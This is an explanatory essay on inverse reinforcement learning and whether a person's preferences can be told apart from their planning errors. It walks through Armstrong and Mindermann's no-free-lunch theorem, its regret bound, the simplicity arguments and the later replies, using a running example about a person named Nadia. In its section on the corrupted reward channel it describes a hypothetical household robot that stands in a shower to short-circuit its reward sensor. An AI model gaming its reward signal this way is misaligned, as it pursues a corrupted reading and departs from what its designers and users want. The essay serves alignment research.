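# Can preferences be separated from planning errors? The no-free-lunch argument and the research on reward identifiability that followed

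## Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from a record of what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each step an agent can take, and searches for behaviour that collects a high total, whereas IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three algorithms for the task in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They proposed using IRL to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Economists have long studied a closely related problem. AI safety researchers took up IRL because a machine that could infer people's wants might then act on them.

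People make mistakes, though. They forget things, misjudge odds and put off what they mean to do, so their behavior reflects both what they want and the errors they make. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can separate the two unless the observer assumes something about how the person plans. Researchers have since tried to work out how strong that assumption has to be, and how much goes wrong when it is false.

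### States, rewards and planners

Nadia is on her sofa at eleven at night, deciding whether to go to bed or watch another episode. Her situation is a *state*, and going to bed and watching are her two *actions*. A *transition* is the move from one state to the next, and it can involve chance. If she goes to bed, she wakes rested, but if she watches, she wakes tired with probability 0.8 and rested with probability 0.2. Her *policy* is the rule for which action she takes, or with what probability she takes it, in every state.

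Suppose her reward function gives 2 for watching, 0 for going to bed, 5 for a rested day and 0 for a tired one. The *discount rate* is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces later rewards. At 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth. The *value* of an action is the total discounted reward she can expect after taking it. Going to bed has a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and watching the episode has a value of 2 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 2.9, so the best policy here is to go to bed.

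An observer who knows the states, actions and transitions sees Nadia start the episode every night and wants to infer her rewards. Perhaps watching gives her a reward of 6 and she is choosing what is best for her. Perhaps the original rewards are right but her discount rate is 0.3, which makes bed worth 1.5 and the episode 2.3. Or perhaps the original rewards and the discount rate of 0.9 are both right, but she persuades herself every night that this time she won't be tired. Her behaviour is the same in all three cases, but an assistant that controlled her television should treat them differently.

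Armstrong and Mindermann use the word *planner* for the function that turns a reward function into a policy, and so links what a person wants to what they do. Nadia's planner includes all of her good sense and all of her errors. An IRL method has to assume some planner before it can infer anything. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call the assumed planner the *behavioural model* and warn that the true relation between human preferences and human behaviour is very complex.

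Ng and Russell assumed that people act perfectly optimally. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, most later methods instead assume that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Mistakes that lose more value are therefore rarer. The exponentials of 4.5 and 2.9 are about 90 and 18, so a Boltzmann-rational Nadia goes to bed roughly five nights in six. If the gap between the two values were 5 instead of 1.6, she would choose the lower-valued action about one night in 150.

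This model fits human behaviour better than perfect optimality on various data sets, and it tolerates occasional mistakes, but it handles systematic ones badly. If Nadia watches the episode nine nights in ten, the model implies that she values it more than going to bed by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. If she actually watches because she consistently overlooks the next morning, that difference has the wrong sign, and another year of observations will only increase confidence in it.

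### Why look for a reward at all

Ng and Russell argued for learning the reward function instead of copying the policy because the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in Jordan Alexander's *Learning from humans*, The Gradient, 2018). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that even a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still applies. Suppose Nadia used to go to bed at eleven, but her job now starts at noon, so she wakes rested whether or not she stays up for the episode. The copied policy would still have her go to bed at eleven, even though her rewards now favour the episode by 6.5 to 4.5.

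The other reason is that a system that imitates people can at best match their performance. Rohin Shah (2018) makes this point in *What is ambitious value learning?*, which distinguishes IRL aimed at imitation from the attempt to learn what people care about, so that a more capable system can achieve it better than they could. Imitation was the usual aim for a long time. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that most earlier work aimed to mimic optimal behaviour in the environments it had data from, and did not try to generalise to new tasks.

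How much an ambiguous reward matters depends on what the system is for. A wrong reward that produces the right behaviour is as good as the true one if the system only has to imitate Nadia. But if it is supposed to manage her evenings better than she does, nearly everything it should do depends on whether she likes the series that much or keeps fooling herself.

### Ambiguity even when nobody errs

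The reward is ambiguous even for an agent that never makes a mistake. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Russell with seeing this in 1998. Ng and Russell then described the ambiguity exactly. They attached rewards to states and proved that a policy is optimal for a list of rewards R if and only if, for every action a,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

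Here γ is the discount rate, P_π is the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and P_a is the table when it takes action a everywhere. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state to an agent that follows its policy. The condition therefore requires that a single departure from the policy, in any state, would not lead on average to a better next state than following the policy would. Every R that meets this condition is a candidate. A reward of zero everywhere always meets it, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

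Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by preferring the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards. This rule yields a usable answer, but the choice is one of convenience and gives no evidence that the selected reward is the agent's own.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) splits the ambiguity into two kinds. The first, *representational* unidentifiability, covers rewards that differ only by a positive scale factor, an added constant, or both. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states produce the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment as rewards of (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for the same states. Amin and Singh recommend fixing a convention in which the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 1. They also include the all-zero reward in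 this category. An agent with that reward is indifferent between all actions and may behave exactly like an agent that has preferences, so no experiment can rule indifference out. Amin and Singh therefore do not require an algorithm to recognise it.

*Experimental* unidentifiability is the more interesting kind, because observing the agent in more environments can remove it. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. An experimenter cannot distinguish these explanations using one maze. If the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that y does attract it. A further maze shows that the agent will settle for y when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, which puts the two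 rewards on a common scale.

They also proved that an experimenter with full control over the transitions can pin the reward down as precisely as anyone likes, apart from scale and constant. The procedure has two stages:

- The experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states by offering direct choices between pairs.
- Then, for each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there for good and a gamble that ends in either the best state or the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds, halving the range of possible answers each time, until they match what the state is worth.

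The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the error the experimenter will tolerate. Amin and Singh concede that nobody has this much control in practice, and they give a method for choosing well from a limited set of environments. Their simulations show how little an observer can learn from a single environment. In ten-by-ten mazes where one square carried a reward of 10 and five others a reward of 1, even the best single-maze method they tried misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5.

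All of this assumes that the agent acts optimally in each new environment. In the gambling stage, every choice is assumed to show what the agent prefers. If the agent is a person who misjudges gambles, the search still converges very precisely, but on a number that combines the person's preferences with the misjudgement.

### When the person errs

Ng and Russell had flagged suboptimal agents as a problem for later work. Armstrong and Mindermann treat such agents as the source of a third kind of unidentifiability, which is worse because observing the agent in many more tasks need not remove it. Suppose an experimenter offers Nadia, at noon, a timer that switches the television off at eleven, and she accepts. Her choice is good evidence that she wants the sleep and knows her evenings go wrong only if we assume she was planning well at noon. The same planner produced her noon and evening choices,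 so someone could equally hold that she wants the episodes and that accepting the timer was the mistake. Hardly anybody would believe this, but their disbelief comes from what people already assume about each other, not from the record of her choices.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the worry in plain words in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), before there were any theorems about it. He starts from an approach he likes, which is to observe what users say and do, infer their preferences, and act to satisfy them. He then removes every practical obstacle by assuming unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use that table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open, with very little progress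 on the general case.

Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person gives a perfect imitation of that person "and no farther", whereas in most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one. IRL can improve on imitation only through its model of the person's mistakes, which determines which parts of the behaviour a system should keep and which it should discard, so the error model is "the main affair". The error models in use at the time were simple, such as random noise in the observations or random choices that favoured better actions, and Christiano objects that people "are not rational agents with some noise on top". He also doubts that there is a clear fact about what a perfected human would do. The most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, and nobody wants a machine to pursue that on their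 behalf.

The essay's claim that predictive accuracy cannot identify the right error model looks solid, because two accounts of Nadia that predict the same evenings get the same score, however many evenings there are. Its other claim, that writing down a model of human imperfections is probably no easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour, deserves less confidence. Christiano offers it as a judgement and allows exceptions. A crude error model does well enough where people behave nearly rationally, as in driving from one place to another, but he doubts the same would hold for designing a city or running a company. How well a crude model would work for tasks between those cases is an empirical question that the essay leaves open.

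Many readers met this argument through *Value Learning*, a series that Shah edited on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, between October 2018 and February 2019. Shah republished Christiano's essay on 3 November and a post by Armstrong two days later, and in that order they form a single argument. Christiano's essay establishes that a system needs a model of human mistakes to do better than humans. The next question is whether machine learning could learn the mistakes and the rewards together, and Shah's answer, in a note above Armstrong's post, is "Not without more assumptions." The remaining option is to write the mistake model by hand. Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018) holds that any such model of a human would be wrong, but lists several assumptions that might still be good enough. Shah chose the posts to make a case, telling a commenter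 at the outset that they would argue that learning human values in this ambitious sense is difficult and "probably not what we should be aiming for".

Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017) opens with a machine that presses one button over and over. If an outsider presses a separate button, X, the machine switches to pressing a second button, and another press of X switches it back. The machine may want to press the first button, in which case X is something like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case X frees it from an unwanted obligation. Or X may change which button it enjoys pressing, in which case the machine is perfectly rational throughout. Armstrong has already given the whole algorithm, so further observation can't settle which reading is right. In his view, everyone has some equivalent of X, because people are physical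 things that others can manipulate. He also claims that, without an assumption about rationality, a person's complete policy is compatible with any reward function, and that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help.

One commenter objected that the example omits the behaviour's effect on survival and reproduction, which would settle the question for a living creature. If pressing X made the creature less likely to survive and reproduce, that would be a reason to treat the new behaviour as a result of damage and the old behaviour as showing the real preference. This may be right, but it assumes that behaviour that harms a creature in this way is a worse guide to what it wants, and Armstrong claimed only that some assumption is needed.

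Armstrong found the result puzzling, because people call themselves and each other irrational all the time, often with good reason. Almost everyone agrees, for instance, that anchoring (letting an irrelevant number pull a later estimate towards it) is an error and not an odd taste for certain numbers. He wanted to know what people assume when they make such judgements, and whether an AI system could assume the same. He did not conclude that people have no preferences, and when a reader of the 2018 version took the post as a case for giving up on IRL, he answered that the aim was now "to make it work".

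## Why behaviour alone does not fix the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann start by removing every practical obstacle, much as Christiano did. Their observer knows the environment and the person's policy completely, even for states the person will never reach, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong lets the observer examine the wiring of the person's brain as well, and holds that even this adds nothing once the policy is known. (That step is open to doubt, since two brains could work differently and still produce the same behaviour.)

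Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that maps it to the person's policy π, so p(R) = π. A pair that satisfies this equation is *compatible* with the observed behaviour. They assume nothing about p, so any function from reward functions to policies counts as a planner.

### A planner for every reward

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the function that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

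The second half of the theorem, which is true by definition, is that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. Observed behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function, and it rules out only the planners that could never produce it.

Suppose Nadia's canteen offers cake or salad, and she takes the cake every day. Each dish gives her a reward somewhere between −1 and 1, the range that Armstrong and Mindermann use. At least three pairs are compatible with her lunches:

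- She picks the dish with the higher reward, and her rewards are 1 for cake and −1 for salad.
- She picks the dish with the lower reward, and her rewards are −1 for cake and 1 for salad.
- She picks cake whatever her rewards are, and both rewards are 0.

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build pairs like these for any policy. For the maximiser, they write a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and combine it with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. For the minimiser, they negate both the reward and the planner. They define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R) and the policy stays the same. The third pair combines a reward of zero everywhere with the planner from the proof. These *degenerate pairs* fit the behaviour trivially, and the same method would have worked if Nadia had always taken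 the salad.

It is tempting to reply that the odd explanations are outnumbered by sensible ones, but counting doesn't help. Let the reward for each dish be −1, 0 or 1, which makes nine possible reward functions. A planner assigns either cake or salad to each of the nine, so there are 2⁹ = 512 planners. Whichever reward function Nadia has, exactly 256 of the planners turn it into choosing cake. An observer who considers all 512 equally likely, whatever her rewards, therefore learns nothing about those rewards from her lunch. Armstrong and Mindermann express the general point as a formula for the probability of a policy given a reward function:

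$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p).$$

The last factor is the probability of each planner. Until someone supplies it, the observer cannot calculate the left-hand side or tell whether a year of eating cake is evidence for or against liking cake.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) states this result in terms of *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits, as H(R, p) > H(π), meaning that the reward and planner together hold strictly more information than the policy. If an observer considers only the three explanations above and finds them equally likely, its uncertainty about Nadia's next lunch is zero, while its uncertainty about the explanation is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Observing more lunches changes neither number. The paper also assumes that anyone who knows the planner and the policy can deduce the reward. This does not always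 hold, because an observer who knew for certain that Nadia's planner ignores her rewards could deduce nothing about them.

### What an ignorant assistant can lose

Suppose an assistant orders Nadia's lunch. Its *regret* is how much less value she gets, by her true rewards, than she would under the best policy. If the assistant always orders cake and she is the minimiser, she gets −1 when she could have had 1, so the regret is 2 per lunch. Always ordering salad has the same regret if she is not the minimiser. If the assistant flips a fair coin, she gets 0 on average in both cases, so the regret is 1.

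An assistant that orders cake with probability q has an expected regret of 2(1 − q) if she loves cake and hates salad, and 2q if she loves salad and hates cake. The larger of these is smallest when q is one half, so the lowest expected regret the assistant can guarantee is 1, half of the maximum.

The same holds in any environment. If π is now the assistant's policy, then

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

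In words, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose under any reward function. To see why, write V(π) for the value of the assistant's policy under R. Reversing the sign of R reverses the sign of every policy's value, so the worst policy under R becomes the best under −R. The two regrets then add up neatly:

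$$[\max V - V(\pi)] + [V(\pi) - \min V] = \max V - \min V.$$

The right-hand side is the most that anyone could lose under R. The assistant's two regrets add up to that amount, so at least one of them is at least half of it. This holds for every R, including the one that makes the amount largest. The assistant cannot tell which of the two rewards it faces, because Nadia's behaviour is compatible with both.

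The lunch example doesn't quite match the published setting. Armstrong and Mindermann allow only policies that choose a fixed action in each state, so their assistant couldn't toss a coin over a single lunch and would risk the full 2. Over many lunches it could alternate. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a similar case in a later theorem of the same type. An agent moves between two states, knowing that one carries all the reward but not which one. Without discounting, no policy has a better worst case than alternating, which loses half of the attainable value whichever state carries the reward.

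The bound covers the worst case but doesn't assign it a probability. Someone who thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that Nadia loves cake and a 5 per cent chance that she hates it expects to lose 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 per lunch by ordering it, and 1 per lunch by tossing a coin. That person should order the cake, and the theorem gives them no reason to hedge. But it does show that the 95 per cent can't have come from the record of her lunches. It came from a belief about the planner, namely that people mostly choose what they like.

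The bound is also a minimum, and an assistant that commits to a guess can do worse. If it orders cake for a Nadia who hates cake, the regret is the full 2. In their introduction, Armstrong and Mindermann call the potential regret "near-maximal". That is fair for an assistant that acts on a wrong guess, but the bound guarantees only half the maximum.

### Why more environments do not help

Amin and Singh's experimenter narrowed down an agent's rewards by changing its surroundings. Suppose the canteen starts charging extra for cake, then moves it to the far end of the room, and Nadia pays and walks every time. Her behaviour fits someone who likes cake enough to pay and walk for it, but it also fits someone who enjoys paying, enjoys the walk, hates cake more than she enjoys either, and always takes the option she will like least. Asking her doesn't help under these rules, because her answer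 is another action, and the same planner would have her praise the cake.

A cleverer sequence of experiments would not get around this. We can treat all the experiments as one large environment, in which the first transition determines which experiment Nadia faces. Her behaviour across all of them is then a single policy in that environment, and the two-line proof applies to it. Amin and Singh's method works because they hold the planner fixed, at perfect optimality, while everything else changes. If the planner may vary freely, it can choose sensibly from one menu and perversely from the next. Requiring the planner to be consistent across tasks would change the problem, but that requirement is itself an assumption about how the person plans.

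### The comparison with Hume

Armstrong and Mindermann describe the result as an instance of David Hume's is-ought problem. Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is, unless a further premise connects the two. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the facts are about behaviour and the conclusion is about the reward function.

The comparison with Hume works well for mistakes but less well for wants. Saying that Nadia is wrong to take the cake applies a standard of good choosing, and that standard can't be found in what she eats. But whether she likes cake seems to be a fact about her, just as what she eats is. The proof doesn't need Hume either. It has one equation with two unknowns, which doesn't determine either of them, just as knowing that a product is 12 doesn't determine its factors.

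Inferring a person's reward from their behaviour requires something more, which could be another fact or a judgement about what counts as an error. Psychology or neuroscience might eventually supply a fact, but somebody would have to make the judgement, and science can't make it for them. Armstrong and Mindermann think a judgement is missing, which is why they call the missing ingredient a *normative assumption*. Their theorem doesn't establish this on its own, since it shows only that a person's policy is not enough to determine their reward, and there may be facts about the person that the policy doesn't include.

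### Who proved the bound

The half-maximal bound has an earlier source. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents that observe rewards directly but through a channel that may distort them. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. They represent such faults by a *corruption function*, which turns the true reward in each state into the observed one. They prove that if any corruption function is possible, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum. The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but it cannot tell whether the readings for baking are the corrupt ones.

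Their proof uses the same reversal as −p(R) = p(−R), with the corruption function in place of the planner. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so the reverse of a true reward r is 1 − r. A true reward r with corruption function C(x) produces the same observations as a true reward 1 − r with corruption function C(1 − x).

Armstrong and Mindermann claimed to introduce the theorem in their 2018 NeurIPS submission, but one of the three reviewers objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved it under the same assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann replied that the earlier work was unrelated to reward inference. The reviewer disagreed, because the earlier paper is about whether an agent can infer its true reward, and still saw little novelty in the bound. However, the reviewer raised the submission's score on other grounds and recommended giving more space to the argument about simplicity.

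In the published paper, Armstrong and Mindermann concede most of the reviewer's point. They credit the bound to Everitt and colleagues and print no proof of their own, although they still call the result for their case "analogous", the word the reviewer had questioned. The reviewer seems to have been right about the bound. Everitt and colleagues had already listed an irrational human who systematically takes suboptimal actions as a source of corruption, and they said their theorem could be adapted to agents that learn from what people do. But they had not split a person into a planner and a reward function and asked which splits fit the person's behaviour.

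### Is it fair to allow any function as a planner?

Neither group found the result surprising. Everitt and colleagues note that if every corruption function is possible, the observed reward effectively has no connection with the true one. An obvious objection to the version with people is that a function that always returns "cake" does no planning. The minimiser is even odder, since she must be able to find the best option and then reliably choose the worst.

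A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* challenged this argument with an example from that morning. The commenter had picked up a kitchen knife and used it to make a sandwich rather than to self-injure. The commenter thought this one choice was enough to rule out the perverse explanations, and that a modest number of similar tests would rule out most of the harmful reward functions. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but a great many remain, and finding the right one takes a huge amount of additional information. He also wanted to see the constraints written out before he would trust them.

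The example doesn't quite show what the commenter claims. Someone who longs for injury but plans by minimising their reward would also have made the sandwich, so the choice alone doesn't rule out that reading. We rule it out because we already believe, with good reason, that people don't long for injury and fail to get it every morning. The theorem allows every planner because it concerns what can be inferred from behaviour without any assumptions, and allowing them all is fair for that question. But the theorem would be a very weak argument that inferring preferences is hopeless, because everyone starts with some assumptions.

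A small assumption can break the bound. In the example with nine reward functions, one such assumption is that Nadia takes the better dish whenever one is worth 1 to her and the other −1. Seeing her take cake then rules out only the reward function with −1 for cake and 1 for salad. An assistant that orders cake two times in three now has a worst-case regret of 2/3, which is less than half of the largest possible regret, still 2. The bound of one half fails because its proof requires every reward function and its reverse to remain possible.

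Everitt and colleagues go on to assume that only a few states can be corrupt, and find that this restriction alone may not be enough. They construct cases with ten risky states, at most two of them corrupt, in which an agent loses 0.9 of a possible 1 per step in the long run, even if it treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. In their setting, better evidence solves the problem. If the agent can check the reward of each state from more than 2q other places, and at most q of those are corrupt, a majority vote gives the right answer. They doubt that the same assumption suits irrational people. This doubt seems justified, because someone who misjudges the future may do so from every state, whereas a sensor may be faulty in only one place, such as the shower.

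An observer also cannot rule out every planner that chooses the worse option, because some people do eat cake they would rather not have eaten. A planner that chooses sensibly about money, work and travel but picks the worse option for dessert describes them reasonably well. Reversals like this, limited to one area of life, are the hard cases because each one is plausible and many combinations of them fit the same behaviour.

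Excluding perverse planners also leaves open how much a person prefers one thing to another. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner has *no regret*, meaning roughly that their average loss against the best policy shrinks towards zero, it can in general recover only the preferred action in each state. It could conclude that Nadia prefers cake to salad, but not by how much. Under the stronger assumption that she is Boltzmann-rational, the paper proves limits on the error in the inferred rewards, which depend on how often she visits each state. But that assumption requires her to estimate the value of every action perfectly, and the paper acknowledges that people with bounded rationality do not.

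Economists who study policy for imperfectly rational people face the same trade-off. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) finds that choosing the best policy takes extensive knowledge of people's preferences and behaviour, which policymakers rarely have. It argues that economists should work with whatever partial knowledge of preferences and errors is credible, rather than fill the gap with convenient assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann also hope that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward would make it possible to infer the rest from data. Their more original claim is that favouring simple hypotheses, the usual way around a no-free-lunch theorem, fails here.

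## Why preferring simple explanations does not help, and the replies

No-free-lunch theorems are common in the theory of learning and search, but they seldom cause problems in practice. The best-known one, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, holds that no search method beats any other on average over all possible problems. The usual reply is to give simple possibilities more weight instead of weighting all possibilities equally. Suppose Nadia has taken the cake a hundred days in a row. "She always takes cake" fits the record, and so does "she takes cake for a hundred days and salad from then on". The second explanation needs an extra clause, so an observer who prefers simple explanations will expect her to take cake tomorrow.

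We can check that guess at lunch tomorrow. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong distinguishes this use of Occam's razor from using it to choose between theories that will always make the same predictions. His example is Angel General Relativity, in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. Because its predictions match those of ordinary general relativity, we can launch a satellite without ruling out the angels.

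Two accounts of what a person wants can also predict the same behaviour forever, yet lead a machine acting on them to do very different things. A commenter on Armstrong's post gave the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. This person may want to give up coffee but be unable to. Or they may really want heroin, since they would seek it out once they had tried it, and be making a mistake by abstaining. With a suitable model of the person's errors, either reading predicts the same behaviour. No later observation will correct a wrong choice between them, so we would have to rely on simplicity alone to choose correctly.

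### Measuring simplicity in bits

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a description of a thing. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program is much shorter than one that lists the tosses. An observer who applies Occam's razor in this form gives each hypothesis a starting weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its complexity, so each extra bit halves the weight.

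Machine learning researchers use a rougher version of the same idea, called regularisation, when they penalise complicated models. Shah warns them in a note at the head of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* that the Kolmogorov version may look alien. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but this doesn't weaken the argument that the razor would fail even for an observer who could. Armstrong himself had at first thought that the razor might solve the problem.

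### Three cheap explanations

The three degenerate pairs from Nadia's canteen exist for any policy π. The *indifferent planner*, p_π, ignores the reward. The *greedy planner*, p_g, takes the highest immediate reward. The reward function R_π gives reward only for following π.

| Pair | What it implies about Nadia | What a program needs besides π |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | She wants nothing and follows π anyway | An instruction to ignore the reward, and a reward of zero |
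| (p_g, R_π) | She wants only to do what π prescribes, and does it | A loop to find the best action, and a test of whether an action matches π |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | She wants only to avoid what π prescribes, and always fails | The same loop and test, with two minus signs |

Each of these additions takes only a few lines of code, and its length doesn't depend on how complicated Nadia is. Each degenerate pair is therefore more complex than her policy by at most a constant number of bits, written *a*.

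The other half of the argument is that no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Any compatible pair (p, R) is itself a recipe for π, because applying p to R produces it. If a short program printed the pair, then the same program with an instruction to apply the planner to the reward would print the policy. Call the length of that instruction b. Then for every compatible pair,

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + a \;\le\; K(p, R) + a + b,$$

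and the same holds for the other two degenerate pairs. This includes the case where (p, R) is the simplest compatible pair there is, so all three are within a constant of the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann run the two steps together. They call a programming language *c-reasonable* if converting any compatible pair into a degenerate one, or reversing its signs, adds at most c bits, and their result holds in every such language.

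An assistant that adopted one of these explanations would be useless or harmful. If it assumed the zero reward, it would have no reason to do anything for Nadia. With R_π it would help her do whatever she was about to do, including her mistakes, and with −R_π it would try to prevent everything she does.

### Reversing both signs

The other proved result applies to every compatible pair, including the correct one. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward produces another compatible pair and adds at most c bits of complexity. Reversing them again restores the original pair and also adds at most c bits, so their complexities differ by at most c bits. Choosing the simpler pair therefore does not reliably distinguish what Nadia wants from its exact opposite.

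A difference of c bits can still matter. With weights of 2⁻ᴷ, the odds between a pair and its negative lie between 2⁻ᶜ and 2ᶜ. If the two minus signs add ten bits, an observer would think the version without them about a thousand times more likely. But the language sets these odds, and no observation would change them. Engineers often minimise a loss function, and a language designed for that might make the reversed pair the shorter one.

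### The part that is only a conjecture

These two results show at most that the razor is close to neutral between the sensible explanation and the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann want to show that it favours the absurd ones, which requires the sensible explanation to be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. If it is d bits more complex, each degenerate pair outweighs it by a factor of at least 2 to the power d − c. They conjecture, but do not prove, that d is large. They call a pair "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They don't define the term formally because a formal definition would probably already solve the problem.

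Part of their evidence is that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of detail. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. To specify a planner with this anchoring effect, one has to state how strong the effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies from person to person. A planner and a reward together also imply an exact regret for the person's own behaviour in every state. This regret is zero everywhere for the first two degenerate pairs, and for the third, Nadia loses exactly 1 at every step. For a reasonable pair, it is a huge and irregular table of numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging bias to social skills, which feel simple to the people who have them but are very hard to write down as an algorithm.

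Detail alone doesn't establish the conjecture, though, because any program for the policy must already reproduce the effect of anchoring on the price of chocolate and wine. The planner-reward pair also specifies which part of the behaviour is a mistake, so the conjecture depends on how many more bits that takes once the policy is known.

Their evidence is that people reach different judgments. Joan Miller compared how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour and found systematic differences. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions in a survey can also change what people say about their own values. A reasonable pair therefore contains information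 that isn't in Nadia's policy about whoever drew up the pair, such as their culture, their personality and how someone asked them the question.

This is better evidence, but it does not show that d is large. Choosing among n candidates takes about log₂ n bits, so a thousand rival standards of rationality would add only ten. The conjecture requires many separate decisions about what counts as a mistake, which nobody can derive from each other or from the behaviour. Five hundred independent yes-or-no decisions of this kind would add five hundred bits. A complete account of one person's errors seems quite likely to involve more than that, but nobody has measured the number.

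Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that takes behaviour and returns preferences. They say this long failure is an indication, not a proof. The closest attempt in economics is *revealed preference*, which infers what people want by assuming they choose rationally. It often works well enough, but it implies that someone who misses a goal they could have reached didn't want to reach it.

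### How much depends on the programming language

All of these complexities depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the character 0 stands for Nadia's reasonable pair and every other pair requires an enormous program. The complexities that any two languages assign differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their claims are false in some languages, so they limit them to reasonable languages, meaning those in which c is intuitively low enough.

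A conference reviewer of an earlier draft by Armstrong and Mindermann objected that the constant might be large, in which case an enormous number of pairs would count as "among the simplest", and asked for an upper bound. The reviewer also complained that the draft assumed without argument that a person's biases are complex even for someone who knows the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann convinced the reviewer on the second point and reworked the theorems for publication, but the published paper still gives no figure for the constant.

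In most inference the choice of language hardly matters, because evidence soon outweighs an initial advantage of a few hundred bits. No evidence ever separates compatible pairs, so here the advantage is permanent. This makes the objection more serious than usual, but it doesn't show that preferring simple explanations helps. A language in which the reasonable pair is short must have the right judgments about bias built into it, so whoever picked that language has made an unacknowledged normative assumption.

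People may have something like such a language. Armstrong has said that splitting behaviour into wants and errors is simple given a human theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and wants to other people. The split will always feel simple to us because we can't easily turn that ability off.

### Other ways of charging for complexity

The program for the greedy pair looks inefficient. To choose among ten actions, the planner evaluates R_π for each one, and each evaluation runs the policy again. A complexity measure that included running time might rule this pair out. An appendix to the paper covers two such measures, one that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length and one that adds the running time itself.

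The indifferent planner passes both tests, because it runs the policy once and returns the result. The greedy planner passes only if we also assume that a planner may read the reward function's source code. It can then recognise code that merely wraps a policy, run that policy once and output the action. This is contrived, and the argument for the second and third pairs is weaker here than in the main text. But the indifferent pair alone is enough to defeat the proposal. Reversing a sign also takes almost no time, so an observer who considered running time as well as program length would still confuse a reward with its opposite.

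Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the other two pairs have very simple planners.

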